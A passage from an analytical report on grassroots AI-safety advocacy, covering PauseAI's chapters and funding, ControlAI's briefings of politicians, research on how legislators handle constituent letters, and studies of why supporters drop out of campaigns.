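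The French chapter is the strongest. Da Rui and Fournes call it the first self-sustaining chapter, with more than a hundred paying members, staff on its own payroll and ten new local groups since December 2025. Paying members have shown more commitment than newsletter subscribers, but a hundred of them spread across the ten new groups alone would average about ten per group. In the same months, the chapter collected AI safety pledges from candidates in the municipal elections and turned its G7 summit campaign into a kit for other chapters to reuse. For a federation-wide campaign on jobs, it held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and recruited six partner organisations. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, agreed that the chapter had influenced public debate on a small budget, notably by challenging a prominent French sceptic of AI risk.

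The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement supporting red lines for AI.

Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, began spending most of his working time on the group in mid-2025. Until then he had largely run it alone, and it had never drawn 50 people to a protest. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) lists what followed, including an open letter to Google DeepMind that 63 politicians signed and a parliamentary debate that the group proposed. Three MPs used the group's notes in their speeches, and one of them later tabled an amendment the group had written. In reply to a reader's questions, Miller added that a documentary screening in Parliament drew two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff. He also said that about 20 volunteers give the group more than three hours a month behind the scenes,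 and perhaps 100 will fairly reliably turn up when asked.

PauseAI UK gives its local groups three jobs: deliver a standard talk on AI risk to one audience after another, take as many members as possible to meet their MP, and advertise protests and organize transport to them. A new leader can learn the talk in an evening, so a leader's departure does less damage.

The group hopes to grow far beyond these numbers. In one scenario, it has 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and 20 of them visit each MP together. Britain has 650 constituencies, so 20 in each would take 13,000. The present 100 would average fewer than one for every six constituencies. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the world at about 20% with the current staff and about 50% with a staff of ten, counting anyone who gives five hours a month.

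Those odds depend on the growth of the protests, whose size Miller describes as doubling roughly every seven months. If the number of volunteers grew at that rate, going from 100 to 10,000 would take nearly four years. The reader who questioned Miller doubted the rate. Half of the 300 people at the February 2026 march came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's existing harms, so the reader counted the turnout for a pause as 20, 20, 40 and 150 over about two and a half years. Miller thought 150 was too low, since many people were there for both groups, but agreed that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. Four turnout figures, the last from a joint march, can't establish a trend.

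### What people did after PauseCon

PauseAI's training conferences, called PauseCon, turn scattered volunteers into chapter founders, or at least bring future founders together. The first, in London in June 2025, had about 60 participants. One of them, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded the next, in Brussels in February 2026. About 80 people from fifteen countries attended its two days of workshops and a public conference in the European Parliament. Da Rui and Fournes report that within weeks, alumni had founded PauseAI Belgium, held the largest AI safety events in Czechia this year, and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. PauseAI Germany gained another full-time organizer.

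One participant described the effect in a comment on their post. A software developer who had learned about AI risk from podcasts watched a recorded talk from the first PauseCon in January and joined the Discord server. In February they travelled to Brussels, where they met people with the same worry in person for the first time. They quit their job and have volunteered full-time since March. Online material had made them worried and willing to act, but it took two days with others in person to change how they spent their time.

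People who cross Europe for a workshop on AI advocacy are already unusual, and some of them would have founded something without the conference. There is no count of what the other participants did. Still, a new national chapter is a good result for one weekend, and phoning all 80 participants a year later to ask what they are doing would be a cheap way to learn more.

### Why some Sierra Club groups did better

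The best evidence on what makes chapters effective comes from the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz, Han and colleagues, 2010) compared its roughly 400 local chapters and groups, using surveys of the organisations and of their volunteer leaders. It scored each on public recognition, member participation and how well it developed leaders.

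Because every group in the association had the same name, national office and cause, the researchers could compare rival explanations for why some groups did better than others. Resources and favourable surroundings mattered, but groups also did better on all three outcomes when they had more committed activists, had built up their organisational capacity and ran a strong programme of activities. The way their leaders worked made a difference too. A later paper from the same project, *Leading Associations* (2013) by Matthew Baggetta, Han and Andrews, used answers from about 1,600 of the leaders. Leaders gave more time when their team members relied on one another's work, shared it evenly and spent a smaller part of their time in meetings.

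These findings refine PauseAI's advice on roles. A table that gives each volunteer a separate field can leave four people in the same chapter working alone. Their jobs need to connect, as when the person who visits unions recruits people for an event that another volunteer has planned. Chapters also have reason to be wary of weekly meetings because of the time they take.

The surveys covered each group at only one point in time, so they can't show whether committed activists made a group effective or an effective group attracted committed activists. The Sierra Club also had hundreds of thousands of members, so its groups started with those who lived nearby, while an AI chapter has to find its first ten members.

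### One call and one letter a month

AI groups could learn from an older model, Results, an American organisation that Sam Daley-Harris founded in 1980 to press governments to end hunger. Its volunteers meet in small local groups every month and join a national conference call with a guest expert. They practise explaining the month's issue aloud in a minute or two, then take one action, usually writing a letter to a lawmaker or a newspaper. Results UK works in much the same way. In 2007, Marshall Saunders, a Results volunteer, borrowed the method for Citizens' Climate Lobby, which wants a fee on carbon with the proceeds returned to households. The lobby now has several hundred chapters and tries to organise one in every congressional district.

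The monthly routine makes a chapter much less dependent on a gifted leader. A new leader only has to open the door, play the call aloud and hand out pens, because the national office has chosen the topic, the speaker and the action. But local volunteers decide less, and Han found that the busiest chapters in her study let volunteers plan. PauseAI Germany offers ready-made topics to groups that want them, which is a sensible compromise because a new group can use these until it has ideas of its own.

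The record of Citizens' Climate Lobby also shows what such chapters can win. Its preferred bill, the Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act, had more than 90 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives by 2022, nearly all of them Democrats, but never came to a vote there. The climate law that Congress did pass that year relied on subsidies instead, so fifteen years of local lobbying had not produced a carbon fee. Volunteers who expect dangerous AI within a few years will find that discouraging, although 90 co-sponsors would be a remarkable number for a bill to pause AI development.

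### ControlAI's staff and Torchbearer's volunteers

ControlAI's paid staff do much of the work that PauseAI hopes its chapters will do. ControlAI can advertise for replacements when employees leave, and it can start work in a new country by hiring someone there. This approach has won over a hundred supporters in the British Parliament, but it costs more. Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at about ten times PauseAI's. The 200,000 people on ControlAI's list also have no particular reason to know each other.

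Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI's staff helped to found, partly fills that gap. Its members can organise among themselves while ControlAI's staff stick to briefing politicians, and lgonza's assessment of ControlAI's British campaign is one example of their work. Because the group is separate, ControlAI doesn't have to supervise volunteers and presumably gets less of the blame if one of them makes a damaging comment to a journalist. But a signer who writes to an MP through ControlAI's website has to find a second organisation, with a different name, before meeting anyone.

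The two approaches differ less in practice. PauseAI Germany has a lobbyist who builds relationships with politicians much as ControlAI's staff do, and the two organisations work closely together there. In June both attended an event at the Bundestag. Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI as the only group building a movement across continents, but the commenter from CeSIA said ControlAI is doing so too.

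### Keeping the message

Each new chapter adds people who speak in PauseAI's name, and many of them joined for reasons other than concern about extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join it are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. The Australians therefore keep to extinction when they talk to politicians and journalists. If somebody raises data centres, they stick to facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

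Other chapters recruit people through wider concerns. The jobs campaign uses worries about employment to introduce people to AI risk, and PauseAI UK presents job losses, autonomous weapons and extinction as points on a single spectrum. This brings in more people, but it works only if some of them move along the spectrum towards concern about extinction. Da Rui and Fournes report that people changed their minds at the citizens' assembly after the London march, which would be evidence of such movement, but someone who was there disputes it. This attendee says that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, one person at each table summarised them, and nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee also heard PauseAI's representative give a speech that did not mention extinction. One person can't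 hear every table, but the assembly is weak evidence that people move along the spectrum unless somebody asked them their views before and after.

Another danger is co-option, where stronger political actors take over a movement for their own ends. A commenter relayed this concern from a group chat whose members are generally hostile to campaigns to stop AI. They argued that public alarm makes politicians feel obliged to act but doesn't specify how, so AI companies, which have more money and better access, shape the response. The result could be rules that entrench the largest companies, or a halt in the West that leaves China in the lead. Their example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887 to regulate US railways. On a common reading, the railways came to control it.

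Another commenter replied that the example concerns the capture of a regulator, which could happen to any attempt at regulation, whether crowds or a few officials had pushed for it. The person who had passed on the argument answered that quiet negotiation is probably harder to hijack than a public movement. Even if so, this is a reason to avoid a public movement only if one can be prevented. Concern about AI is already spreading, and da Rui and Fournes expect it to find more hostile outlets if nobody organizes it.

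PauseAI's main defence is its structure. Every chapter adopts a charter and a few documents that set out the values, mission, public positions and code of conduct, which it may add to but not contradict. Chapters use the name under a brand licence that the global organisation can revoke. Local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national chapter, which passes important ones to the global communications director. The global organisation is also taking control of chapters' web domains and social media accounts, but had not finished by June.

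The other defence is the demand for a pause under a binding treaty, which is concrete enough that supporters can tell when a law doesn't provide one. Grace wants every Firebell member to endorse a single statement for the same purpose, and that statement would make drift easier to police.

These measures protect PauseAI better against its own chapters than against companies or governments. A licence can't stop a minister from announcing a "pause" that binds only the smaller developers. Revoking a licence would also have little effect on a chapter whose members have become friends, as PauseAI hopes they will, because they could keep meeting under a new name. The licence doesn't cover PauseAI US, which shares the name but isn't accountable to the federation. A commenter told da Rui and Fournes that whatever either organisation does will reflect on the other, and that only a change of name,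 not a disclaimer, would prevent this.

Experienced people may protect the movement better than documents do. A volunteer suggested that PauseAI draw up guidelines for ethical investors, and an Australian director who liked the idea raised it at a meeting of national chapters. A chapter working alone might have worked on the guidelines for six months, but within minutes a representative with a background in climate campaigning warned that companies could use them to look responsible without changing anything, and gave examples from greenwashing.

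### Money

PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023, or at most about $200,000 a year. Divided among fifteen countries, that would be about $13,000 each. By Fournes's figure, the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone. In June, da Rui and Fournes wrote that their money would run out in October 2026. They needed $300,000 a year to keep operating, and about $1 million to add two regional organizers, a fundraiser and more support for chapters. With $3.5 million, they could have five regional organizers and increase chapter funding roughly tenfold.

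The British chapter faced an earlier deadline. Under the new federal model, national chapters raise their own money, and the global organisation could fund PauseAI UK only until the end of June. The chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in the weeks after Miller's post it raised about £5,000, enough for 18 days. By July, it was appealing for core funding and had about three months of money left at its lowest level of spending, which moved its deadline to October as well.

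A funding shortfall at the global organisation would affect some chapters more than others. France has its own members' fees and payroll, while a group of six volunteers in a smaller country relies on the global organisation for its newsletter, Discord server, flyers and the people who answer new applicants. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post asked how PauseAI was explaining the October date to its chapter organizers, who would want to know whether this support would still exist in six months.

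Some donors hesitate because of where a group has chapters, which better fundraising won't fix. One agreed that PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not given, mainly because companies develop frontier AI in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI has no chapters in either. This person guessed that a treaty was about three times as likely to succeed if American politicians started it than if Australian politicians did. An Australian volunteer answered that countries outside the US-China rivalry can propose terms that neither power could propose without seeming to give in. Both are guesses, but the first is a fair reason for an American donor to prefer an American group.

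In late November, the month after PauseAI's money was due to end, Humans in Control founder Vael Gates argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots organisations had still received very little funding compared with the rest of AI safety, and that grassroots advocacy was arguably the field's most underfunded part, given its urgency and potential. Scarcity also makes groups timid, so they miss chances to do something ambitious. Gates thinks the window for slowing AI down is probably short and wants money to arrive within weeks, since it takes time to move and more time to produce results.

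Gates is an interested party, and the post consists mostly of summaries that the organisations wrote about themselves. PauseAI's accounts make it easy to believe that grassroots groups have little money. It is harder to know whether more money would produce results quickly, because a grant can keep an existing organizer in their job but can't give a new chapter a year of shared meetings in two months. If the window is as short as Gates believes, the first money should probably go to people who already know the volunteers in their city, and only then to founding new groups.

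## From supporter to constituent

Suppose Ruth, the pharmacist from Columbus, has given her talk at the hospital and now writes to her representative about the software that let two wrong doses through. Her letter goes to an office in Washington, where an intern may be the only person who reads it to the end.

### Inside the office

Staff first check that Ruth lives in the district, because House members generally answer only their own constituents. British MPs do the same, so a letter without a postal address is usually wasted. Staff then send requests for help with a late benefit payment to a caseworker, and opinions to a legislative correspondent, one of the most junior people in the office. According to *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, the correspondent logs the letter and looks for a reply that the office has already approved. Ruth receives that reply if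 it fits her letter.

If no stock reply fits a letter, senior staff help write a new one and almost always have to approve it. In one study, 42% of members approved new replies themselves. The first letters on a subject can therefore make an office decide its position, but once a reply exists, later letters can't. Most offices probably have a stock reply about AI in general by now, but fewer will have one about pausing the development of superintelligence.

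The letter also adds to the office's count of constituent mail. About two-thirds of offices compile a weekly report on what constituents write about, and 8% never do.

Ruth has a lot of competition. In 2013, 58% of offices received more than 1,000 messages a week, and the volume has grown since. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that Congress receives more than 81 million calls a year, though that figure probably covers messages of every kind (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). That averages about 2,900 a week for each of the 535 members. A House member can employ at most 18 full-time staff, and perhaps a third of them work on constituents' messages.

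Little of this mail seems to affect policy. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* reports a survey of staff in 26 offices. Junior staff logged messages as little more than "for" or "against" a bill, and thought most were poorly informed, too late or unrelated to the member's current work. They also said that tools for writing to Congress with almost no effort had made the mail less valuable.

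### Form email, letter, call and visit

Staff estimate that at least two-thirds of incoming messages, and perhaps as many as 90%, are form emails, which an organisation writes and its supporters sign. An office that gets 1,500 messages a week would therefore get between 150 and 500 personal ones. Fifty form emails about AI would be about 3% of that week's mail, while fifty personal letters would be between a tenth and a third of the personal messages. In a survey of congressional staff, 70% said that fewer than 50 personalised messages could be enough for an undecided office to consider doing what the writers asked.

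Other surveys rank the forms of contact in much the same way. In a 2005 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, 44% of staff said that personal letters would have a lot of influence on an undecided member, compared with 3% for identical form letters. Half believed that organisations sent form messages without the knowledge or consent of the people named on them. These results appear in *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*. The foundation's 2010 survey, *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill*, found that 97% of staff thought constituents' visits to the Washington office had some or a lot of influence on an undecided member, and 94% thought the same of visits to local offices.

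The ranking makes sense because effort is a sign of how much a constituent cares. A form email, like a petition signature, takes almost none. A personal letter takes Ruth an evening and gives the office a local story that the member can repeat in a speech. A phone call takes only a minute and is usually just added to a tally, but somebody has to answer it. A visit might cost Ruth a morning's pay, but it gets her 15 to 30 minutes with an aide who can ask questions and may recognise her next time.

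Staff told the foundation that constituents have influence, but told LegBranch's researcher that constituents' messages rarely do. Some of the foundation's respondents were probably being polite about voters. The foundation also asked about undecided members, whereas much of the mail concerns subjects on which members took sides long ago. Many members have not yet taken a side on superintelligence, so a letter about it may have more influence than a letter about abortion.

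All of these surveys predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how staff regard a personal letter now that AI can write one.

### When voters write, do votes change?

Two experiments have measured legislators' votes rather than opinions. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan reported on an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators. Those legislators received only about three emails each, yet they were 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to vote for the bill.

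Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar test by phone in Michigan (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015). Randomly chosen legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill, and the calls raised support by about 12 percentage points. The effect of 65 calls looked slightly smaller than that of 22 or 33, but the experiment was too small to compare the three groups. Michigan has 148 state legislators, so at that rate, calls to half of them would have added about nine votes.

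A plausible explanation is that legislators often don't know what their voters think. In 1963, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared opinion in congressional districts with what the members thought it was. The correlation was 0.63 on civil rights, which was widely debated, but only 0.19 on foreign affairs. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson later gave some New Mexico legislators survey results from their own districts, and those legislators voted more in line with local opinion than the others did. If AI is more like foreign affairs in 1963, a member could learn something new from a few letters. The letters could also mislead, since people who write them aren't typical voters.

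Neither experiment shows that three emails would move a member of Congress. New Hampshire's legislators earn $200 for a two-year term and have no personal staff, so whoever read those emails was probably the person who cast the vote. Each represents about 3,000 people, and the same ratio of emails to residents would mean about 760 emails to a member of the US House. Michigan's state representatives each have about 90,000 residents, and scaling up 22 calls in the same way gives about 190 calls. The two estimates differ by a factor of four, which suggests that population is a poor way to scale the effect. Members of Congress also face stronger pressure from their parties and well-funded lobbies, and each experiment covered a single bill.

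### ControlAI's letters and its briefings

ControlAI's British letters look ineffective compared with its briefings. An estimated 10,000 emails produced five to ten politicians' signatures, while 48.5% of the politicians briefed signed. Both figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who are allied with ControlAI, and outsiders can't check the email estimate.

The comparison changes when measured in hours of work. ControlAI had about three advisers briefing British politicians for 16 months, or some 7,700 working hours. lgonza counts more than 160 meetings. If each was with a different politician who had yet to sign, about 78 signed as a result, at roughly 100 adviser hours per signature. At two minutes each, the 10,000 emails took about 330 hours, or between 33 and 67 hours per signature, and this was the spare time of people who couldn't have briefed a politician anyway. The comparison is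 unfair to the advisers, who also did other work in those hours, including helping with an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. But it doesn't support dropping the emails.

The two figures also measure different points in the same process. ControlAI describes its work as a funnel that runs from first contact to a briefing, then a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. Suppose ControlAI asks 100 MPs for a meeting and 20 agree. If 48.5% of those 20 sign, that makes about ten signatures. If letters from constituents persuade another ten MPs to take the meeting, the total rises to about 15. All five extra signatures would count as results of the briefings, even though the letters led to those meetings.

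Getting a meeting may well be harder than persuading the member who attends it. The two houses of Parliament have more than 1,400 members. ControlAI has held about 160 meetings, some of them with members of the devolved legislatures, so it has met at most about one in nine members of Parliament's two houses. Raising that share would help more than improving a briefing that already convinces half its audience.

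ControlAI could test whether letters from constituents make MPs more likely to accept a meeting. It could choose half of the MPs it hasn't met at random, ask subscribers in those constituencies to write, and request meetings with the MPs in both halves two weeks later. With about 300 MPs in each half, the test could reliably detect a rise in acceptance from 11% to about 19%. ControlAI has 50,000 British subscribers, an average of 77 per constituency, so if 5% of them wrote, each MP in the chosen half would get about four letters.

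Ten thousand emails is still only about 15 for each of the 650 constituencies. Around 200,000 people, or about 300 per constituency, wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, a campaign Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 for a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. By lgonza's count, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Signing a motion commits an MP to little, and Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff and a public that had already heard of climate change. Even so, we can't tell from the ControlAI figures what letters on that scale would achieve.

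### Informing politicians or backing them up

The groups disagree about what politicians lack. ControlAI's approach assumes they mostly lack information. When ControlAI began, few politicians anywhere had taken a public position on extinction risk and they faced little public pressure to do so, yet half of those it briefed signed. PauseAI points to a European politician who agreed with its argument but wanted to see more public support before acting.

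Both could be right, because acting on a statement is riskier and takes more work than signing it. A signature takes a minute and offends hardly anyone. Voting against one's party, or spending a year on a bill that the technology industry dislikes, can damage a career, so a politician will want to know that voters would notice. The 48.5% is therefore good evidence that briefings produce signatures, but much weaker evidence that they would produce votes.

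Experiments with lobbyists also suggest caution. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2024), M. J. Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer found that lobbying had no significant effect on legislators' positions in four field experiments in two state legislatures. But the experiments involved only three lobbyists, who met each legislator once or twice, and lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships that last for years.

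AI companies can also brief politicians, and far more often. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. As lgonza acknowledges, ministers and backbenchers are different audiences. Still, a small group is unlikely to win by holding more meetings than Google, but it can bring constituents who want AI development slowed.

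Most constituents don't contact their member of Congress in a given year. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025), written testimony for the House hearing, reports a survey of 1,001 American adults in which about 22% said they had done so in the past year. Neblo, a political scientist, thinks the true share is about one in seven because people overstate their civic activity. Among those who hadn't contacted their member, more than 47% said it was too difficult or took too long, and more than 40% believed that members didn't care about their concerns.

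PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, deals with the first obstacle by letting a supporter send an email in about a minute. The second is harder to remove, because a form email gets a form reply, which will confirm the supporter's suspicion that nobody cares. Activoice would be more useful if PauseAI followed up with each sender a few weeks later to ask what the office had replied and invite them to a meeting.

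PauseAI's Australian volunteers already hold such meetings. At the meeting that left a volunteer demoralised, the aide was the wrong person to see. Volunteers can easily avoid this by asking in advance who handles AI. In a 2017 survey summarised in the Partnership for the Public Good's *Congressional Management Foundation Releases Report*, 79% of congressional staff said that advocacy groups should get to know the legislative assistant who handles their issue. The aide also said that no constituent had raised the subject, but the volunteer's visit changed that. If another member of the chapter visits in March and a third in May, the aide will be able to report that three constituents have raised it.

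Neblo has also tested deliberative town halls, in which researchers invite a random sample of a member's constituents, rather than relying on activists, to discuss an issue with the member online. He told the hearing that no member had ever lost their constituents' trust or approval by holding one. A chapter could ask its representative to hold one on AI. The chapter might learn that other constituents don't share its fears, but if they did, the member could not dismiss them as the usual campaigners.

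### Letters that a machine wrote

Staff trusted personal letters because they took effort to write, and AI has removed most of that effort. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent state legislators letters written by students and by GPT-3, an early language model. According to ECOticias, an environmental news site, they sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 legislators, who replied to 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 wrote much worse than any current chatbot, so the gap has probably closed. A reply shows only that an office took the sender for a real person, not that the letter changed a vote.

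Campaigns have since used AI on a large scale. The same article cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that an AI-powered platform generated at least 20,000 emails during a fight over Southern California rules on pollution from gas appliances. The regional air-quality board voted the rules down in 2025. The emails may not have changed any board member's mind, but anyone who learns about them will trust later emails less, including genuine ones.

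British offices are struggling with the volume of correspondence. A caseworker told *The Guardian* that about half of the emails to one Labour MP now involve some form of AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). Many of the senders are presumably real constituents who wanted help with their spelling. Politicians use AI too, and Davey (2026) notes in *The Slop Gap* that the MP Mike Reader was criticised for using it to help answer constituents.

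The Washington Post (2026) reports that each congressional office largely decides for itself how to use AI, and that staff poorly understand the few official rules. By December 2025, 150 House members' offices had licences for Microsoft's AI assistant, and the rest were due to get them in January. The head of the House's digital service told a hearing that inventors had recently demonstrated tools that sort messages automatically and detect how constituents feel about an issue.

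If such tools become common, rewording a form letter will achieve little. Software that groups messages by meaning will put 500 differently worded letters about superintelligence in one pile, as an intern does with identical ones. Ruth's letter would still stand out, because it names a hospital and describes two mistakes, and an aide could phone her to check. A group that warns about uncontrolled AI would also embarrass itself by flooding a legislature with machine-written mail. It could instead ask each supporter to write three sentences about why they are worried, and send them uncorrected.

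### The midterms and three bills

Constituents also vote. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Analysts differ over how much AI mattered in the election. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue, and WilmerHale expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well.

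These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since candidates talk about many things that don't decide elections. Exit polls can't easily settle the matter because they usually ask voters to pick their most important issue from a short list, and someone who picks the cost of living may be thinking of an electricity bill they blame on a data centre. Candidates also campaigned mostly on harms other than extinction, which is more sobering for groups worried about that risk. A member who won on jobs and chatbots may be willing to regulate AI but has no mandate for a pause.

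Public records in most American states show who voted, though not for whom. A campaign with its signers' names and postal addresses could check its list against these records and remind signers who didn't vote in November to vote in the next primary. It should probably phone them, since Nickerson's emails did little to raise turnout.

Between elections, supporters need something specific to ask for, and Congress now has three AI proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* in Transformer, all three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, official testing, and a power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies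 and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

None of these bills is law, and any that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. That gives Ruth a reason to write in the first weeks of the year and ask whether her representative will co-sponsor one. A question about a named bill is easy for the correspondent to log and awkward for the office to answer with a general letter about innovation. If the reply avoids the question, she and another member of Daniel's group can ask to meet the aide who covers technology. If the bill gets a hearing, the group can phone that week. If the representative signs on, she can write to thank them, which few people do. Each request follows from the office's last answer, so the office has to deal with the same people and the same question several times.

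Environmentalists did this on a larger scale in 1985, as the political scientists Linda Fowler and Ronald Shaiko recount. The House had replaced a strong bill to clean up hazardous waste with a much weaker one. The Sierra Club mobilized its members in more than 200 congressional districts, and after five months of continuous pressure the House passed a stronger version, 391 to 33. The House had passed a similar bill the year before, so the Sierra Club was pushing representatives back to a position most of them had already held.

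Asking for a bill also means asking for less than many of these campaigners want. Even the SAFE AI Act would only permit limits on the pace of development, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. PauseAI wants a pause under a binding treaty, and some of its members will see a year spent on the MONITOR Act as wasted. A chapter could ask for both a bill and a pause, but congressional staff advise visitors to stick to one request, and an aide who hears two will probably write down the easier one.

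## Why supporters drop out and what keeps them

Ruth's exchange with her representative's office could take a year, but it ends if she stops writing in March. Campaigners call the loss of supporters over time attrition. It takes several forms, and a group that doesn't distinguish them will probably try to fix the wrong one.

### Four ways to lose a supporter

An email address stops working when its owner closes the account or leaves the job it came with. Messages to it then come back as hard bounces, which the group can count after every mailing. A hard bounce doesn't show whether the person has lost interest, since someone who signed with a work address and then changed jobs may care as much as ever. The group can still reach that person only if it has another way to contact them, such as a phone number.

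Other people keep the same email address but stop reading the emails. Recorded opens don't reliably show who is reading, so a group might count people as lapsed if they haven't clicked a link or taken an action in six months. That count will still include some people who regularly read the emails.

A chapter can easily count the volunteers who stop coming if it keeps an attendance list and defines dropping out, for example as missing three meetings in a row. Without a list, it notices only the people whose absence leaves a job undone.

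A leader who is burning out may still attend every meeting until they resign. Psychologists who follow Christina Maslach describe burnout as exhaustion, growing cynicism about the work and a feeling of achieving little. To detect it, someone has to ask the leader how many hours they worked last week, whether they would take the role again, and who else could run the next meeting.

If a group with 5,000 addresses loses 50 of them and one chapter leader in the same month, its report will show a loss of about 1%, even though losing the leader may close a chapter.

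### Willing people who never sign

Campaigns start losing supporters before anyone joins a list, as happened with the Dutch petition against cruise missiles. About 3.75 million people signed it in 1985, in a country of about 14.5 million.

In *Why Social Movement Sympathizers Don't Participate* (1994), Oegema and Klandermans distinguish two ways a willing person can end up not signing. Erosion is when people stop being willing, and nonconversion is when they stay willing but never act. A survey after the event can hardly tell these apart, because people forget or revise what they once intended, so the researchers interviewed the same people before and after the campaign. Such panels are rare. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of recruitment to a climate demonstration, attributes the shortage of research comparing participants with people who stayed at home to the difficulty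 of organising these panels.

The interviews appear to come from surveys described in a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards. The surveys covered samples of the public in four Dutch communities, and all the activists in those four and six others. *Tekenen voor vrede 1985-1986* ("Signing for Peace"), an archived data set on the petition, includes questions about what the people around each respondent thought and how campaigners had approached the respondent to sign.

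About 18 of every 100 people who had meant to sign the campaign's petition changed their minds (erosion), and about 12 still meant to sign but never did (nonconversion). Some of those who changed their minds probably identified with two groups that took opposite sides, which van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) call cross-pressure in *The social psychology of protest*. A Dutch churchgoer who voted for the Christian Democrats, for example, might have belonged to a parish that backed the petition, while the party led the government that was about to accept the missiles.

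If every person who was still willing had signed, the campaign would have had 82 signatures for every 100 people who were initially willing. If nobody had changed their mind and the same share of willing people had signed, it would have had 85. Nonconversion and changes of mind therefore reduced signatures by about the same amount, but a reminder can help only with nonconversion. An email saying "you haven't signed yet" won't persuade someone whose family has talked them out of it.

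The Dutch petition is unusually similar to the AI petitions. It also asked for a minute's effort against a possible catastrophe that few signers had experienced directly, and the decision lay with a government. But the Dutch campaign had a fixed date, local volunteers to collect signatures, and a concrete target. *Kruisraketten Ongewenst*, a student thesis on the protests, puts it at 48 missiles at one base, Woensdrecht. Dutch signers were also done once they signed, while AI groups want people to carry on for years, which leaves much more time for erosion.

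An AI group could repeat the study for the step after signing. It could ask new signers whether they would come to a local meeting, then, four months later, phone 200 of those who said yes. Those who no longer want to come count as erosion, while those who still want to but haven't come need an invitation or a meeting nearer home. The calls would take about 17 hours at five minutes each.

### What people say they would do

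The best-known polls about AI measure what people think, but rarely what they would do about it. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a Future of Life Institute poll that autumn, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The majorities Wiblin cites for 2026 also reflect people's opinions.

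In surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, around a quarter of Americans have said they definitely or probably would join a campaign to press elected officials to act on global warming, but only one or two in a hundred said they were in one. Even firm intentions are unreliable. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review of research, much of it on health behaviour such as exercise and screening, found that only about half of the people who intended to do something did it. The figure for the Dutch petition was higher, at 70%, but signing is about the easiest thing a campaign can ask people to do. If a poll showed that 10% of American adults would write to Congress about AI, that would be encouraging, but a campaign should expect fewer than 26 million letters.

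### Leaving and coming back

Some people who leave a campaign return to it or take up the same cause elsewhere. *Patterns of Protest* (Corrigall-Brown, 2011) reports that two-thirds of Americans have at some time belonged to a social movement, attended a protest or taken part in another form of contentious politics. The book draws partly on surveys that followed a group of Americans from their last year of school in 1965 into middle age. After first joining in, people may stay in the same organisation, transfer to another, drop out for a time and return (which Corrigall-Brown calls "individual abeyance"), or leave for good. Corrigall-Brown expects transfers and temporary absences to be more common than permanent exits.

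According to Simiti's review of research on disengagement, Klandermans found a similar mix when the Dutch peace movement was shrinking. Some activists stayed, some moved to other movements or causes, and some gave up activism.

These paths make retention harder to measure. A volunteer who leaves a PauseAI chapter in May and joins Torchbearer in June is still working for the cause, though the chapter has lost her. If another stops in May because her father is ill and returns the following spring, a six-month retention figure will count her as lost. A chapter could record why each volunteer leaves and ask whether it may phone in six months. That takes one conversation, and few are likely to refuse.

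### Thirteen who stayed and thirteen who left

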